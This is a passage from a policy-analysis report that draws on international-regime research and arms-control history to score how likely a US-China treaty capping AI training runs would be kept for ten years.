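The evidence that malignancy matters weakens again when all the main variables go into one model. Breitmeier and colleagues ran logistic regressions, which estimate how each variable changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. In their basic model of compliance, the coefficient for malignancy was −0.06 with a standard error of 0.43, so they could not distinguish it from zero. The coefficient for uncertainty was −1.98, which means that each step up the uncertainty scale, which had at most three levels, cut the odds of high compliance by about 86% (e^−1.98 ≈ 0.14). One step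 would lower a regime's chance of high compliance from 75% to about 29%.

Compliance is the outcome closest to "kept", and uncertainty is the feature that predicts it most consistently.

### Malign and poorly understood at once

Malignancy may look weak because its effect depends on how well the parties understand the problem. In the Oslo-Seattle data, Underdal found that good knowledge muted the effect of malignancy, while the combination of high malignancy and high uncertainty was, in his word, "lethal" to problem-solving. Invented success rates show what such an interaction looks like:

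| | Benign | Malign | Cost of malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well understood | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Poorly understood | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

A researcher who averaged across a sample of mostly well-understood problems would conclude that malignancy hardly matters. One plausible reason it matters more for poorly understood problems is that a government that dislikes a limit can use doubt about the problem as an excuse. Once the doubt is gone, the government has to admit that it does not want to bear the cost of complying.

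Data from the International Regimes Database only partly support this. Breitmeier and colleagues found a similar but weaker interaction for how much regimes improved the problem, and none for compliance. They also found that the sum of the two scores predicted poor results better than either score alone. That suggests both features matter, but it can't show that each makes the other worse.

They then searched for combinations of conditions that were associated with success or failure. A good understanding of the problem appeared in all but one of the combinations that led to high effectiveness in the Oslo-Seattle data, and in every such combination in the International Regimes Database. Some combinations were based on only two or three cases, and many regimes still failed on well-understood problems. Understanding the problem well seems nearly necessary for success, but not sufficient.

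In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes tended to fail when the problem was malign and poorly understood, and either laggards (states that resist action) held the power or the decision rules were demanding. An AI cap between the United States and China fits this pattern uncomfortably well, because each country can veto any decision and the one with more computing power may be the more reluctant.

In these datasets, "uncertainty" means uncertainty about the problem. For AI, that would include how dangerous large training runs are and what limit would reduce the danger. It does not include doubt about who would win a race, which can give both governments a reason to sign an agreement.

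Uncertainty can also fall after an agreement begins. In both datasets, regimes that improved knowledge of their problem did better. The average partial correlation was 0.59 with behavioural change in Oslo-Seattle and 0.28 with compliance in the International Regimes Database. Successful regimes may find it easier to pay for research, so the correlations don't prove that knowledge came first. Still, they give some reason to think that a dialogue in which the two governments compare methods for testing models could make a later limit easier to keep, even though the dialogue itself limits nothing.

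### Regimes that got worse

Breitmeier and colleagues also tested whether their model could explain changes within a regime from one period to the next. The model did fairly well with improvements. It correctly predicted 72% of the increases in behavioural change in Oslo-Seattle and 80% of the increases in compliance in the International Regimes Database. It missed every decline that occurred, and none of the declines it predicted took place.

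Catching most improvements is less impressive if a model predicts improvement too often. The published percentages for compliance fit only one set of counts: 15 increases, 31 cases of no change and no declines. The model was right in 21 of these 46 cases, whereas predicting "no change" every time would have been right in 31. However, the researchers treated any movement in the model's score as a prediction of change, and warned that this would predict change too often. The Oslo-Seattle results for behaviour were better, with nearly three-quarters of 19 cases correct.

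The dataset contains no declines in compliance, so it can't show which features make a breakdown likely. This is a serious gap for forecasting whether a limit will be kept, because a limit is kept only if it goes ten years without a breakdown. Even a small annual risk adds up over that time. A limit with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of lasting ten years, and a 10% annual risk lowers that to 35%.

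Regimes do decline. Young gives the example of the North Pacific fur seal regime, which worked for a time and later collapsed. To estimate how often regimes break down, a forecaster has to look at other cases, above all arms control, where major powers have broken important agreements.

The model may also have missed declines because coders updated its main inputs (the nature of the problem, the distribution of power and the voting rule) only at major turning points. If a new government takes office or a new technology makes cheating more profitable, compliance may collapse before anybody changes a score. The value of cheating on an AI agreement could change with each generation of AI models, so it would be unwise to score the problem once at signing and assume that the score holds for a decade.

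### Mitchell's objections

Mitchell thinks studies of this kind have not taken problem structure seriously enough. All of his objections matter to a scholar who wants to know whether institutions work, but not all of them matter to a forecaster.

One objection is that problem structure shapes the institutions states build. Suppose a malign problem directly lowers compliance by 30 percentage points, but negotiators who face one write stronger inspection into the treaty, which raises compliance by 20 points. The total effect is −30 + 20 = −10 points. A forecaster needs only this total, although a scholar of inspection has to isolate the 20. If structure dictated every detail of design, comparing regimes could never show that design mattered, but a forecaster could predict the result from structure alone.

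However, if intrusive inspection kept past agreements from failing and neither government will allow it for AI, the relevant figure is closer to −30 than to −10.

The same problem affects a finding that seems to favor a demanding limit. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expected states to break deep obligations more often than shallow ones. In the International Regimes Database, however, deep and dense rules were associated with higher compliance, with an average partial correlation of 0.40, while whether rules were legally binding made almost no difference. States may write demanding rules only where they already expect to keep them. If so, tightening a draft AI treaty would not necessarily improve compliance. But if the two governments signed a demanding cap, a forecaster could reasonably become more confident that they meant to keep it.

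Mitchell also complains that the major studies chose cases that differed in both problem structure and design. He would prefer to compare agreements that address nearly the same problem, such as the eight multilateral agreements on high-seas tuna. That would be a better way to learn which designs work, but it would not help show how much structure matters, because the tuna agreements vary very little in structure.

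His objection to a single malignancy score does damage a forecast that relies on one. The evidence is in a footnote by Breitmeier and colleagues. They found that when interests were highly incompatible, compliance was better if power lay with "pushers", the states that lead the call for action. The correlation between pushers' power and compliance was 0.53, compared with −0.14 where interests largely converged. The pattern reversed when they measured malignancy by the incentive to cheat instead. Their overall score adds the two measures together, so a forecaster who used it to match AI to past regimes could easily draw the wrong lesson.

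The remaining objection is that success means different things for different problems. An ozone treaty works if emissions fall and stay down, whereas a fisheries treaty works if catches fall, the fish recover and catches then rise again. Scoring a fisheries treaty by whether fishing had declined could therefore mark a recovered fishery as a failure. Pooling such scores would distort forecasts as well as causal claims.

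Asking whether the major powers observed the central limit for ten years avoids most of this, because the same question applies to fishing limits and missile limits. Some limits are still more demanding than others. Mitchell notes that states may ban a harmful activity when they have affordable alternatives and only slow its growth when they don't. States may therefore have kept a ban because they had an affordable alternative, and a company that wants to train a larger model may not have a good one.

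Young argues that regime design often matters more than whether a problem is benign or malign. He points out that generally friendly states have managed Atlantic tuna badly, while Cold War rivals built a successful regime for Antarctica. These cases are good evidence that problem structure doesn't by itself determine whether a regime succeeds, but weaker evidence about how much structure matters on average, because even a strong tendency has exceptions. Antarctica may also have been an easier problem than the rivalry among the regime's members suggests.

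### Which treaties have measurable effects

A much larger review covers subjects outside the environment. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 statistical evaluations of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Of the six subjects they compared, only trade and finance had treaties that consistently achieved their intended effects, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed a comparison by subject in advance, so the researchers did not choose it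 because the results looked striking.

Problem structure could explain the success of trade treaties. Countries are tempted to cheat, but raising a tariff in breach of an agreement harms foreign exporters, who notice at once, and their government can respond with a tariff of its own. Another possible explanation is that trade is easier to study, since customs offices record what crosses the border. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the other treaties either did not work or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did.

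The negative result for environmental treaties contrasts with the findings from the two regime datasets. Young reports that half of the Oslo-Seattle cases produced changes in behaviour and that 35% played a significant role in solving the problem. In the International Regimes Database, regimes had a significant or very strong influence in 52% of the cases where problems had improved. Part of the difference probably comes from who did the measuring. Young observes that political scientists who write case studies tend to credit regimes, while quantitative researchers, mostly economists, tend to doubt their effects. Some economists argue, for example, that countries would have cut ozone-depleting chemicals anyway.

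That dispute matters less for forecasting whether states will keep a limit, since a limit they would have observed anyway is still kept. A treaty that requires nothing new can have perfect compliance and no measurable effect. The review is therefore better evidence on whether an AI treaty would be worth having than on whether it would last.

Its findings on design are still relevant. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion, did better, while provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference. The latter finding seems to count against inspection, but less so in a two-country agreement, where each side can punish a violation by resuming the race and can use inspection to learn when to do so. Human rights treaties lack that threat, because a government gains nothing by responding to abuses abroad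 with abuses at home.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to have larger effects, which might favour a deal between two countries. However, the review excluded two-country treaties, so applying the pattern to the United States and China would extrapolate beyond its data.

*Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, reports that treaties had the largest effects in studies that measured from the date of signature. Studies that measured from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman concludes that treaties work more through socialization and shared norms than through law. Alternatively, governments may adjust as soon as they sign, so that studies starting later compare one period of compliance with another. If Hoffman is right, good behaviour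 just after signing may be a poor basis for forecasting behaviour years later.

### Carrying the results over to AI

These results are enough to reject weighting all regimes equally. Regimes did worse when their problems were malign or poorly understood, and treaties on some subjects have had effects that treaties on others have not. However, the correlations are modest and fall far short of justifying an estimate based entirely on one closely matched regime.

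Uncertainty deserves a large weight, because poor understanding of the problem was associated with worse results on every outcome in both datasets. None of the five features measures it directly. The pace of technical change is the closest, since fast change keeps making the parties' knowledge out of date, but slow-moving problems can be poorly understood too. Scoring uncertainty separately would be safer than relying on pace to capture it.

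Almost all the regime data are environmental, which is the larger difficulty. All 23 regimes in the International Regimes Database deal with the environment or natural resources, as do 12 of the 14 in Oslo-Seattle. The other two are satellite telecommunication and nuclear non-proliferation from 1945 to 1995, and Edward Miles wrote both case studies. So the only evidence about a weapons regime in either dataset is his interpretation of the non-proliferation regime.

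The difference between environmental and security agreements probably affects malignancy more than uncertainty. If a country cheats on a fisheries quota, its neighbours lose some fish but can survive the loss while they decide what to do, whereas cheating on an arms agreement may give it the power to coerce or defeat them. If conflicting interests do more harm when security is at stake, the Oslo-Seattle figure of −0.11 understates the effect of malignancy for AI, and a forecaster should give malignancy more weight than the environmental record alone justifies.

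## Scoring private firms, the pace of change and distributional stakes

The role of private firms, the pace of technical change and distributional stakes can each be scored from 0, where agreement is easiest, to 1, where it is hardest. The scores below are for the binding limit on training runs. They are judgements, and a reasonable person could change most of them by 0.1 or 0.2.

### Private firms

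The score for this feature has to cover who owns the technology, how many firms there are, and whether those firms would gain or lose from the rule.

Ownership matters because a government can stop its own programme with an order, but usually needs a law, and perhaps a court case, to stop a company. Companies own almost all of frontier AI. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) names Huawei as the owner of the chips at one of China's largest AI data centres. Private ownership probably gives a company less protection from the government in China than in the United States, so Beijing may find it easier to impose a limit at home.

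The number of firms matters most once an agreement is in force. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a government could send auditors to all of them, and each has rivals with a motive to report it. According to Epoch AI, the chip designer Nvidia has disclosed that four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. China's data centres are more scattered. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 facilities across over 60 companies, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. A Chinese regulator could still start with the biggest sites, but outsiders would have little published information for checking its work.

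A rule is easier to apply when an industry has only a few large companies, but it is also harder to agree on, because each company has more reason to fight it. Suppose a limit would cost the industry $10 billion. If five companies would lose $2 billion each, any one of them could sensibly spend tens of millions on lobbying to stop it. If 5,000 companies would lose $2 million each, most would leave the lobbying to others. Large AI companies can also argue that what hurts them hurts the country, and some people in Washington already think so. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", warned in June that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

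Trade secrets give companies another reason to resist inspection. An inspector who checks the size of a training run may also learn how the company did it, which is worth a lot to competitors. Chemical firms had a similar worry about weapons inspectors, but an AI company would be opening its records to a body that the government of its main foreign rivals helps to run.

Some firms might gain from a cap, but more of the large firms would probably lose than gain. A company that is behind would be glad to see the leader stopped, and even the leader might like to avoid the cost of the next round if its rivals avoided it too. But a cap would restrict these companies' core business, unlike the audits that six of them accepted under the White House accord. It would also reduce demand for chips.

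| Part of the score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Governments own and run the activity | Mixed | Companies own nearly all of it | 1 |
| Number of firms | A handful in each country | Dozens | Thousands | 0.25 |
| Firms' interests | The main firms gain | Divided | The main firms lose | 0.75 |

The average is (1 + 0.25 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 0.67. The 0.75 for firms' interests is the least certain score. Lowering it to 0.5 would reduce the average to 0.58, and raising it to 1 would increase the average to 0.75.

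Two quite different industries can have the same average score. If thousands of mostly state-owned enterprises carried out an activity and would lose by limiting it, the activity might score 0.25, 1 and 0.75, which also averages 0.67. It would be a poor match for AI, so it is safer to compare past regimes with AI on each part separately and then average the differences.

### How a fixed limit loses its meaning

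A cap on training limits computing operations, but governments would sign it because of what the resulting models can do. As researchers find better methods, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so an unchanged cap permits more capable models each year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

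Suppose training became more efficient at the same rate, and the two governments fixed a limit for three years:

13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197

By the end, a company training exactly at the limit could produce a model that would have required a training run about 2,200 times larger on the day of signing. The limit would have to fall to 1/2,200 of its original size to keep excluding the same models.

That is probably too pessimistic, because the 13-fold figure measures the cost of running models, not of training them. Some of the fall also comes from cheaper chips, which don't help a company whose limit is set in operations. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of computing. If they are comparing growth rates, computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year. Removing that effect leaves a fall of about 8.5-fold a year, or roughly 600-fold over three years.

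Competition accounts for more of the fall. The cost of a given score drops 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until their rivals catch up. Developers also train small models on the output of large ones. Under a cap, they would have no new very large models to use for this, so progress below the limit might slow, although researchers who could no longer make their models bigger would have more reason to look for better methods.

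Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found only a 3.2-fold fall on one mathematics benchmark. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a much faster fall in the computation needed to match an ability that an earlier model already had. That quantity is closer to what a training cap limits, but the estimate leaves out proprietary models whose training computation is unknown.

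The last column of the table below gives the time until a training run within the limit could produce the ability the governments fear, assuming that at signing it would take a run 100 times the limit.

| Yearly improvement | What the limit permits after three years | Time to use up a 100-fold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 34 times as much | 3.9 years |
| 5- to 10-fold | 125 to 1,000 times | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
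| 8.5-fold (13-fold without cheaper chips) | about 600 times | 2.2 years |
| 13-fold | about 2,200 times | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | 216,000 times | 1.1 years |

Even the slowest rate uses up a 100-fold margin in less than half of the ten years for which the limit has to hold.

The limit would also burden companies more over time, even as it protected people less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. If the money available for a single run grew as fast, a company whose largest affordable run just met the limit at signing could afford one 4³ = 64 times as large three years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

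A lapse in the agreement would also be hard to reverse. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. If a company trained a dangerous model during a lapse, governments might have about a year before a similar model could run on home computers.

A forecaster can score pace by estimating how long it takes for a fixed limit to permit ten times as much as it did at signing. A year or less scores 1, five years scores 0.5, and twenty years or more scores 0. If nobody can measure this, the forecaster can estimate how soon a party could defeat the rule's purpose without breaking its text. For AI, a rate of 13-fold a year gives eleven months, which scores 1, and a rate of 3.2-fold a year gives two years, which scores 0.88, so a score of 0.95 is reasonable.

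### Agreements that change with the technology

Negotiators can plan for changing circumstances. They might put a numerical limit in an annex that a joint committee can revise without a new treaty, or let the agreement expire after a few years so that the parties have to negotiate again. With a 13-fold yearly improvement, a limit that the committee resets every three years drifts by a factor of about 2,200 between reviews. Yearly reviews cut the drift to a factor of 13, and quarterly reviews to 1.9.

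The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has made the fullest case for flexible agreements. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) uses the 1962 coffee agreement, which set export quotas, as an example. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. Both sides could sign because the agreement had a limited term. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

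Her team also coded 234 randomly chosen agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and rated 60% of them as facing high uncertainty about future conditions. More than half of the agreements had a fixed term. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* reports that states use fixed terms more when uncertainty is high, as her theory predicts. This shows how states write agreements in uncertain conditions, but it is weaker evidence that flexible agreements last longer. For that claim, she relies more on theory and on cases like coffee.

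Koremenos objects to counting an agreement as dead just because it has dropped off a list of treaties in force, since its parties may have meant it to end and then replaced it. A forecaster coding past cases should therefore count a series of five-year limits as "kept" for ten years if the major powers observed them without a gap, but not if the first one lapsed and nothing followed.

Flexibility also has drawbacks. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* explains that rigid terms may stop states from signing, or lead to widespread violations when compliance becomes burdensome, while loose terms encourage states to drop their obligations whenever these become inconvenient. A state that expects its partner to leave also has less reason to invest in complying. If either country withdraws from a two-country treaty, the treaty ends. The most common exit clauses require six or twelve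 months' notice, which would give a company plenty of time to prepare a large training run for the day the limit ended.

For AI, the bigger difficulty is that both governments must consent to any revision. The coffee producers had six to eight years between changes, whereas an AI committee might have a few months. Its members would have to agree on how fast methods were improving, and the estimates above range from 3.2-fold to 60-fold a year. A government that wanted a looser limit could argue for the low figure. If the old limit stays in force whenever the committee disagrees, that government can get what it wants by refusing to agree. The treaty could instead tighten the limit automatically unless both governments agreed to stop, but the burden would then grow on schedule, and governments would be more tempted to leave.

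Regular reviews also depend on the parties being able to learn from experience. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* presents a formal model in which renegotiation becomes less useful when there is more "noise", meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement didn't cause. There would be plenty of noise under an AI cap. If Chinese models caught up in the second year, American officials might never find out whether the cause was the cap, better Chinese methods or smuggled chips.

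Flexibility clauses are a good reason to think that an AI limit could stay in force after its original number becomes outdated. They don't lower the score for pace, because that score describes the problem before anyone designs a treaty for it. If a past regime coped with fast change by adjusting its rules, a forecaster should still score it high for pace and record the adjustment clause separately. Otherwise, the regime's good design would make the problem look easier than it was.

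### Distributional stakes

Fearon, in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, models cooperation on almost any subject as a problem in which states first bargain over which of many deals to adopt, then have to enforce it. The longer a deal is likely to last, the more reason states have to hold out for better terms. The patience that helps states keep an agreement can therefore make it harder to reach, which is another reason a limited term may help.

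How unevenly the gains fall is separate from how large they are, though the two are easy to confuse. If a cap prevented a catastrophe, the total gain would be enormous, but the two governments could still fail to agree on who should give up what. A government may also reject a deal it would gain from because its rival would gain more.

Suppose a cap is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. Let *k* be how much each government dislikes a gain by the other, so that the value to the United States is

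4 − 6k

If *k* is 0, Washington cares only about its own gain and accepts. At 0.5 the deal is still worth 1 to Washington, but above two-thirds its value is negative and Washington refuses. Doubling the benefits to 8 and 12 doesn't help, because 8 − 12*k* also turns negative above two-thirds. Dividing the original benefits equally does help. If China gave up 1 so that each side got 5, both would value the deal at 5 − 4 = 1 when *k* = 0.8. At *k* = 1, even an equal split is worth nothing to either side.

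The division depends on who has more to give up, and at present that is clearly the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales to compare Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. It estimates that Horinger's working chips are equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12%. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

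Suppose negotiators set the cap at the amount of training Horinger could do in 90 days. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity, so it would reach the cap in 90 ÷ 14 ≈ 6.4 days if it used its chips equally well. Washington would see a rule that stopped an American company after a week but let a Chinese one keep training for three months. Beijing could answer that a cap on training would let American companies use their extra chips to run far more copies of their existing models, so a limit that looked generous to China might preserve much of the American advantage.

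The gap looks different on other measures:

| Measure | China compared with the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One of China's largest AI sites against the largest American one | 7% | Cottier and Bye |
| Total computing power of chips produced, Huawei against Nvidia | about 4% (25 times less) | Somala and Bye |
| Capacity of all data centres, in gigawatts | about 43% (over 24 against 56) | Everlyn and colleagues |
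| Capability of models | six to nine months behind | Sacks, in Moriarty |

The chip figure comes from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* by Somala and Bye (2026), who think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because of export controls. The gigawatt figure counts ordinary data centres as well as those built for AI, and published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. The gigawatt figure also makes China look closer than it is, because less efficient chips do less computation per watt.

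Both governments will care about where the gap is heading. Epoch AI projects that the Horinger site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind. It expects Nvidia's advantage in high-speed memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. China's strength is electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's power construction could help it close the gap. If Beijing expects to gain ground, then like the African coffee growers in 1962, it will not want to fix today's shares for long, while Washington, like Brazil, would like to lock them in.

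American officials and legislators talk as though their *k* were high. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in September that the country must not lose the AI race, according to *US cannot lose AI race to China* (IANS, 2026). *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports similar worries from Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks, who are alarmed by the prospect of even a small Chinese lead.

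Beijing's public language is about access. *AI meets APEC* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes making AI "more accessible, inclusive and beneficial to all" as a priority for the region. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026) criticises protectionism and calls for openness. A country that is behind and short of chips would say this whether or not it hoped to overtake the leader, so these statements don't show that China cares less about relative position.

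A limit scores 0 on distributional stakes if all parties gain about equally or don't mind who gains more. It scores 0.5 if the gains are uneven but a payment, an exemption or a longer deadline could even them out. It scores 1 if it would take away an advantage that one party considers vital to its security and that no payment could replace. A cap on AI training scores about 0.9 rather than 1 because both countries would benefit from avoiding a disaster and the United States could ask for something in return. Someone who thinks that leads in AI are short-lived could defend 0.7.

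### Counting each difficulty once

Underdal's broader terms overlap with these features. Malignancy covers conflicts of interest and the incentive to cheat, so it includes much of what distributional stakes measure. A forecaster who scored both would count the American lead twice. Suppose a past regime matches AI on four features and differs by 0.6 on distributional stakes. The average difference over five features is 0.6 ÷ 5 = 0.12. Adding malignancy as a sixth feature, with another difference of 0.6 for the same reason, raises the average to 1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2. The regime then looks two-thirds further from AI without any new information about it. It is better to leave malignancy out of the weights and use it as a rough check on them.

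Uncertainty deserves its own score because it consistently predicted poor results in the regime data, but it needs a narrow definition. Koremenos's is too broad to use here. Her coders could mark an agreement as highly uncertain if shocks might substantially change who gained from it, or if nobody knew how it would work in practice. By that standard, a sudden improvement in Chinese chips would count under uncertainty, pace and distributional stakes. In this report, uncertainty has the narrower meaning used in the regime datasets, and pace covers how fast the technology changes, even if everyone expects the change.

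The table assigns the most easily confused difficulties to a single feature.

| Difficulty | Count under | Do not count again under |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors would see a company's methods | Verifiability | Private firms |
| Companies lobby against a limit that would cost them sales | Private firms | Distributional stakes |
| The cap stops American runs but not Chinese ones | Distributional stakes | Private firms |
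| Better methods let more capable models fit under the cap | Pace of change | Uncertainty |
| Nobody knows what size of run is dangerous | Uncertainty | Pace of change |

Trade secrets fit the scoring least neatly because they make companies lobby harder and also make inspection harder. The 0.75 for firms' interests is based only on lost business, and would be too high if it also included trade secrets.

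Some features also change one another over time. If a committee kept lowering the cap to keep up with better methods, smaller and smaller runs would need permission. A rule that applied to five companies in the first year might apply to hundreds by the third, and the score of 0.25 for the number of firms would have to rise. A forecaster who expects the cap to fall should therefore score the private firms again for year three. This is not double counting, because the governments would face a second difficulty.

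## Scoring nuclear, chemical, biological and naval arms control

Arms control treaties are natural comparisons for a limit on AI training because they also bound rivals who feared each other. To compare them, a forecaster needs scores for dual use and verifiability as well as for private firms, pace and distributional stakes.

The best source for dual use is the dataset in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which covers 24 technologies that states have turned into weapons since the Industrial Revolution. It rates each technology on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be hardest when a technology is difficult to distinguish and widely integrated, because inspectors are then badly needed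 but would see too much. The dual use score here is the average of two numbers. The first is 1 if military and civilian uses look alike and 0 if they don't. The second is 1 if the technology is used everywhere and 0 if it has only a few specialised uses.

A cap on AI training scores 1. Vaynman and Volpe left computers out of their dataset because a computer is not itself a weapon, but in a brief discussion they rated high-performance computers and semiconductors as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They also warn against blaming the technology for the lack of agreements on such goods, because states have had little reason to limit them.

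Verifiability scores 0 if each side can catch violations with its own satellites and spies, 0.5 if catching them takes intrusive inspections the parties can tolerate, and 1 if nobody has found a form of inspection that is both adequate and acceptable. AI training gets 0.75. Satellites can see large data centres but not what the chips inside are computing, and an inspector who could see that might learn the company's methods. A more hopeful forecaster could choose 0.5. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who argued that the difficulties could shrink to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if negotiators concentrate on chips and prepare verification methods in advance.

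### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, drew on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report described a United Nations Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine, refinery and plant producing bomb material in the world, and would supply fuel to national power stations and inspect them. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history appears in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, point out that governments in the 1940s discussed nothing comparable for any other weapon. They think the proposal got as far as it did because the bomb was spectacular and a terrible war had just ended.

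The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, so the case counts as an agreement not reached. According to Hatz's review, one study concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and its scientists would still have known how to build more, while the Soviet Union would have had neither the bombs nor the knowledge. China could raise a similar objection to a cap on new training runs, because the cap would leave American companies with the models they had already trained.

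The Baruch Plan scores 1 on distributional stakes for that reason. It scores 0.9 on verifiability, because there were no satellites and Stalin's government would not have let foreigners run its mines. Dual use scores 0.5, because civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart but the technology has few uses. Private firms hardly mattered, so all three parts of the score for private firms are 0. Pace scores 0.5, because the physics was moving quickly but a ban on all national production would not have gone out of date as fast as a numerical limit.

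Twenty-two years later, many of the same governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were still hard to tell apart. As Vaynman and Volpe explain, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for use in a bomb. In 1967 an American official admitted that spies could often find a nuclear facility but could rarely tell what it was doing. The negotiators therefore banned only the weapons and required states without them to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

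States could accept inspections because the nuclear industry was isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention risks outside the industry. President Johnson helped calm them by offering to open America's civilian nuclear plants to inspection. It would be harder to limit what an AI inspector sees, since the same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army.

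The treaty scores 0.5 on dual use and 0.5 on verifiability. On private firms, it scores 0.25 for ownership, 0 for number and 0.5 for interests, because states ran most of the industry and the few companies involved could gain from trade as well as lose from inspection. Pace scores 0.2 because nuclear technology still has the same few uses, although centrifuges made enrichment cheaper from the 1970s. Distributional stakes score 0.5. The treaty was very unequal, since five states could keep their weapons and the rest had to do without, but the rest got civilian technology and, in many cases, an American or Soviet guarantee of protection.

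The treaty took effect in 1970 and counts as reached and kept. The largest powers that promised to stay non-nuclear, such as West Germany and Japan, kept that promise for ten years and have kept it since. Rosenthal and Stern, also excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, recall that John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 of 10, 15 or 20 nuclear states by the end of 1964. There are nine today, and only three of them got the bomb after 1970. Iraq, Libya and North Korea cheated, but they were not major powers.

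This success is only weak evidence about whether two rivals will limit themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing they wanted, and mostly agreed to stop other countries from catching up. According to a study of the Baruch Plan's failure in Hatz's review, the superpowers found a shared interest in non-proliferation only after each could destroy the other. The United States and China could similarly agree to keep AI from everyone else, but that would be different from agreeing to cap their own training.

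### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology's military uses as hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, and its integration as low in the military and high in the civilian economy. Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, an antifreeze ingredient, are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Armies have given chemical weapons only to specialised units, while the civilian chemical industry makes more than 70,000 substances and supplies nearly every other industry. These ratings give a dual use score of (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

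Formal talks on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980, and Western governments insisted on inspecting sites. Once the Soviet Union accepted this in 1987, the hardest question was how to check thousands of civilian plants without exposing military bases or commercial secrets. Governments had inspected chemical companies for decades to prevent pollution and accidents, so the companies knew what an inspector needed to see and helped the negotiators write rules that kept the rest confidential.

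The main protection is managed access. Inspectors can enter any site, but the host may lock documents and equipment in safes and cover sensitive machinery. For example, a company could let inspectors test for traces of nerve agent without showing them how it makes a new plastic.

Managing access to an AI data centre would be harder than managing access to a chemical plant. A sample may be enough to identify a banned chemical, but a banned training run differs from a permitted one mainly in size, and a company could split its records to make one large run look like several small ones. Inspectors would probably have to check every large job at a site, and would need a way to do so without reading the code.

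Verifiability scores 0.5. Private firms score 0.75 for ownership, 1 for number and 0.25 for interests. The interests score is low because the companies did not make their money from nerve gas. The average is 0.67, the same as for AI, but the two industries differ by 0.5 when each part is compared separately, mostly because there are many more chemical firms than AI firms.

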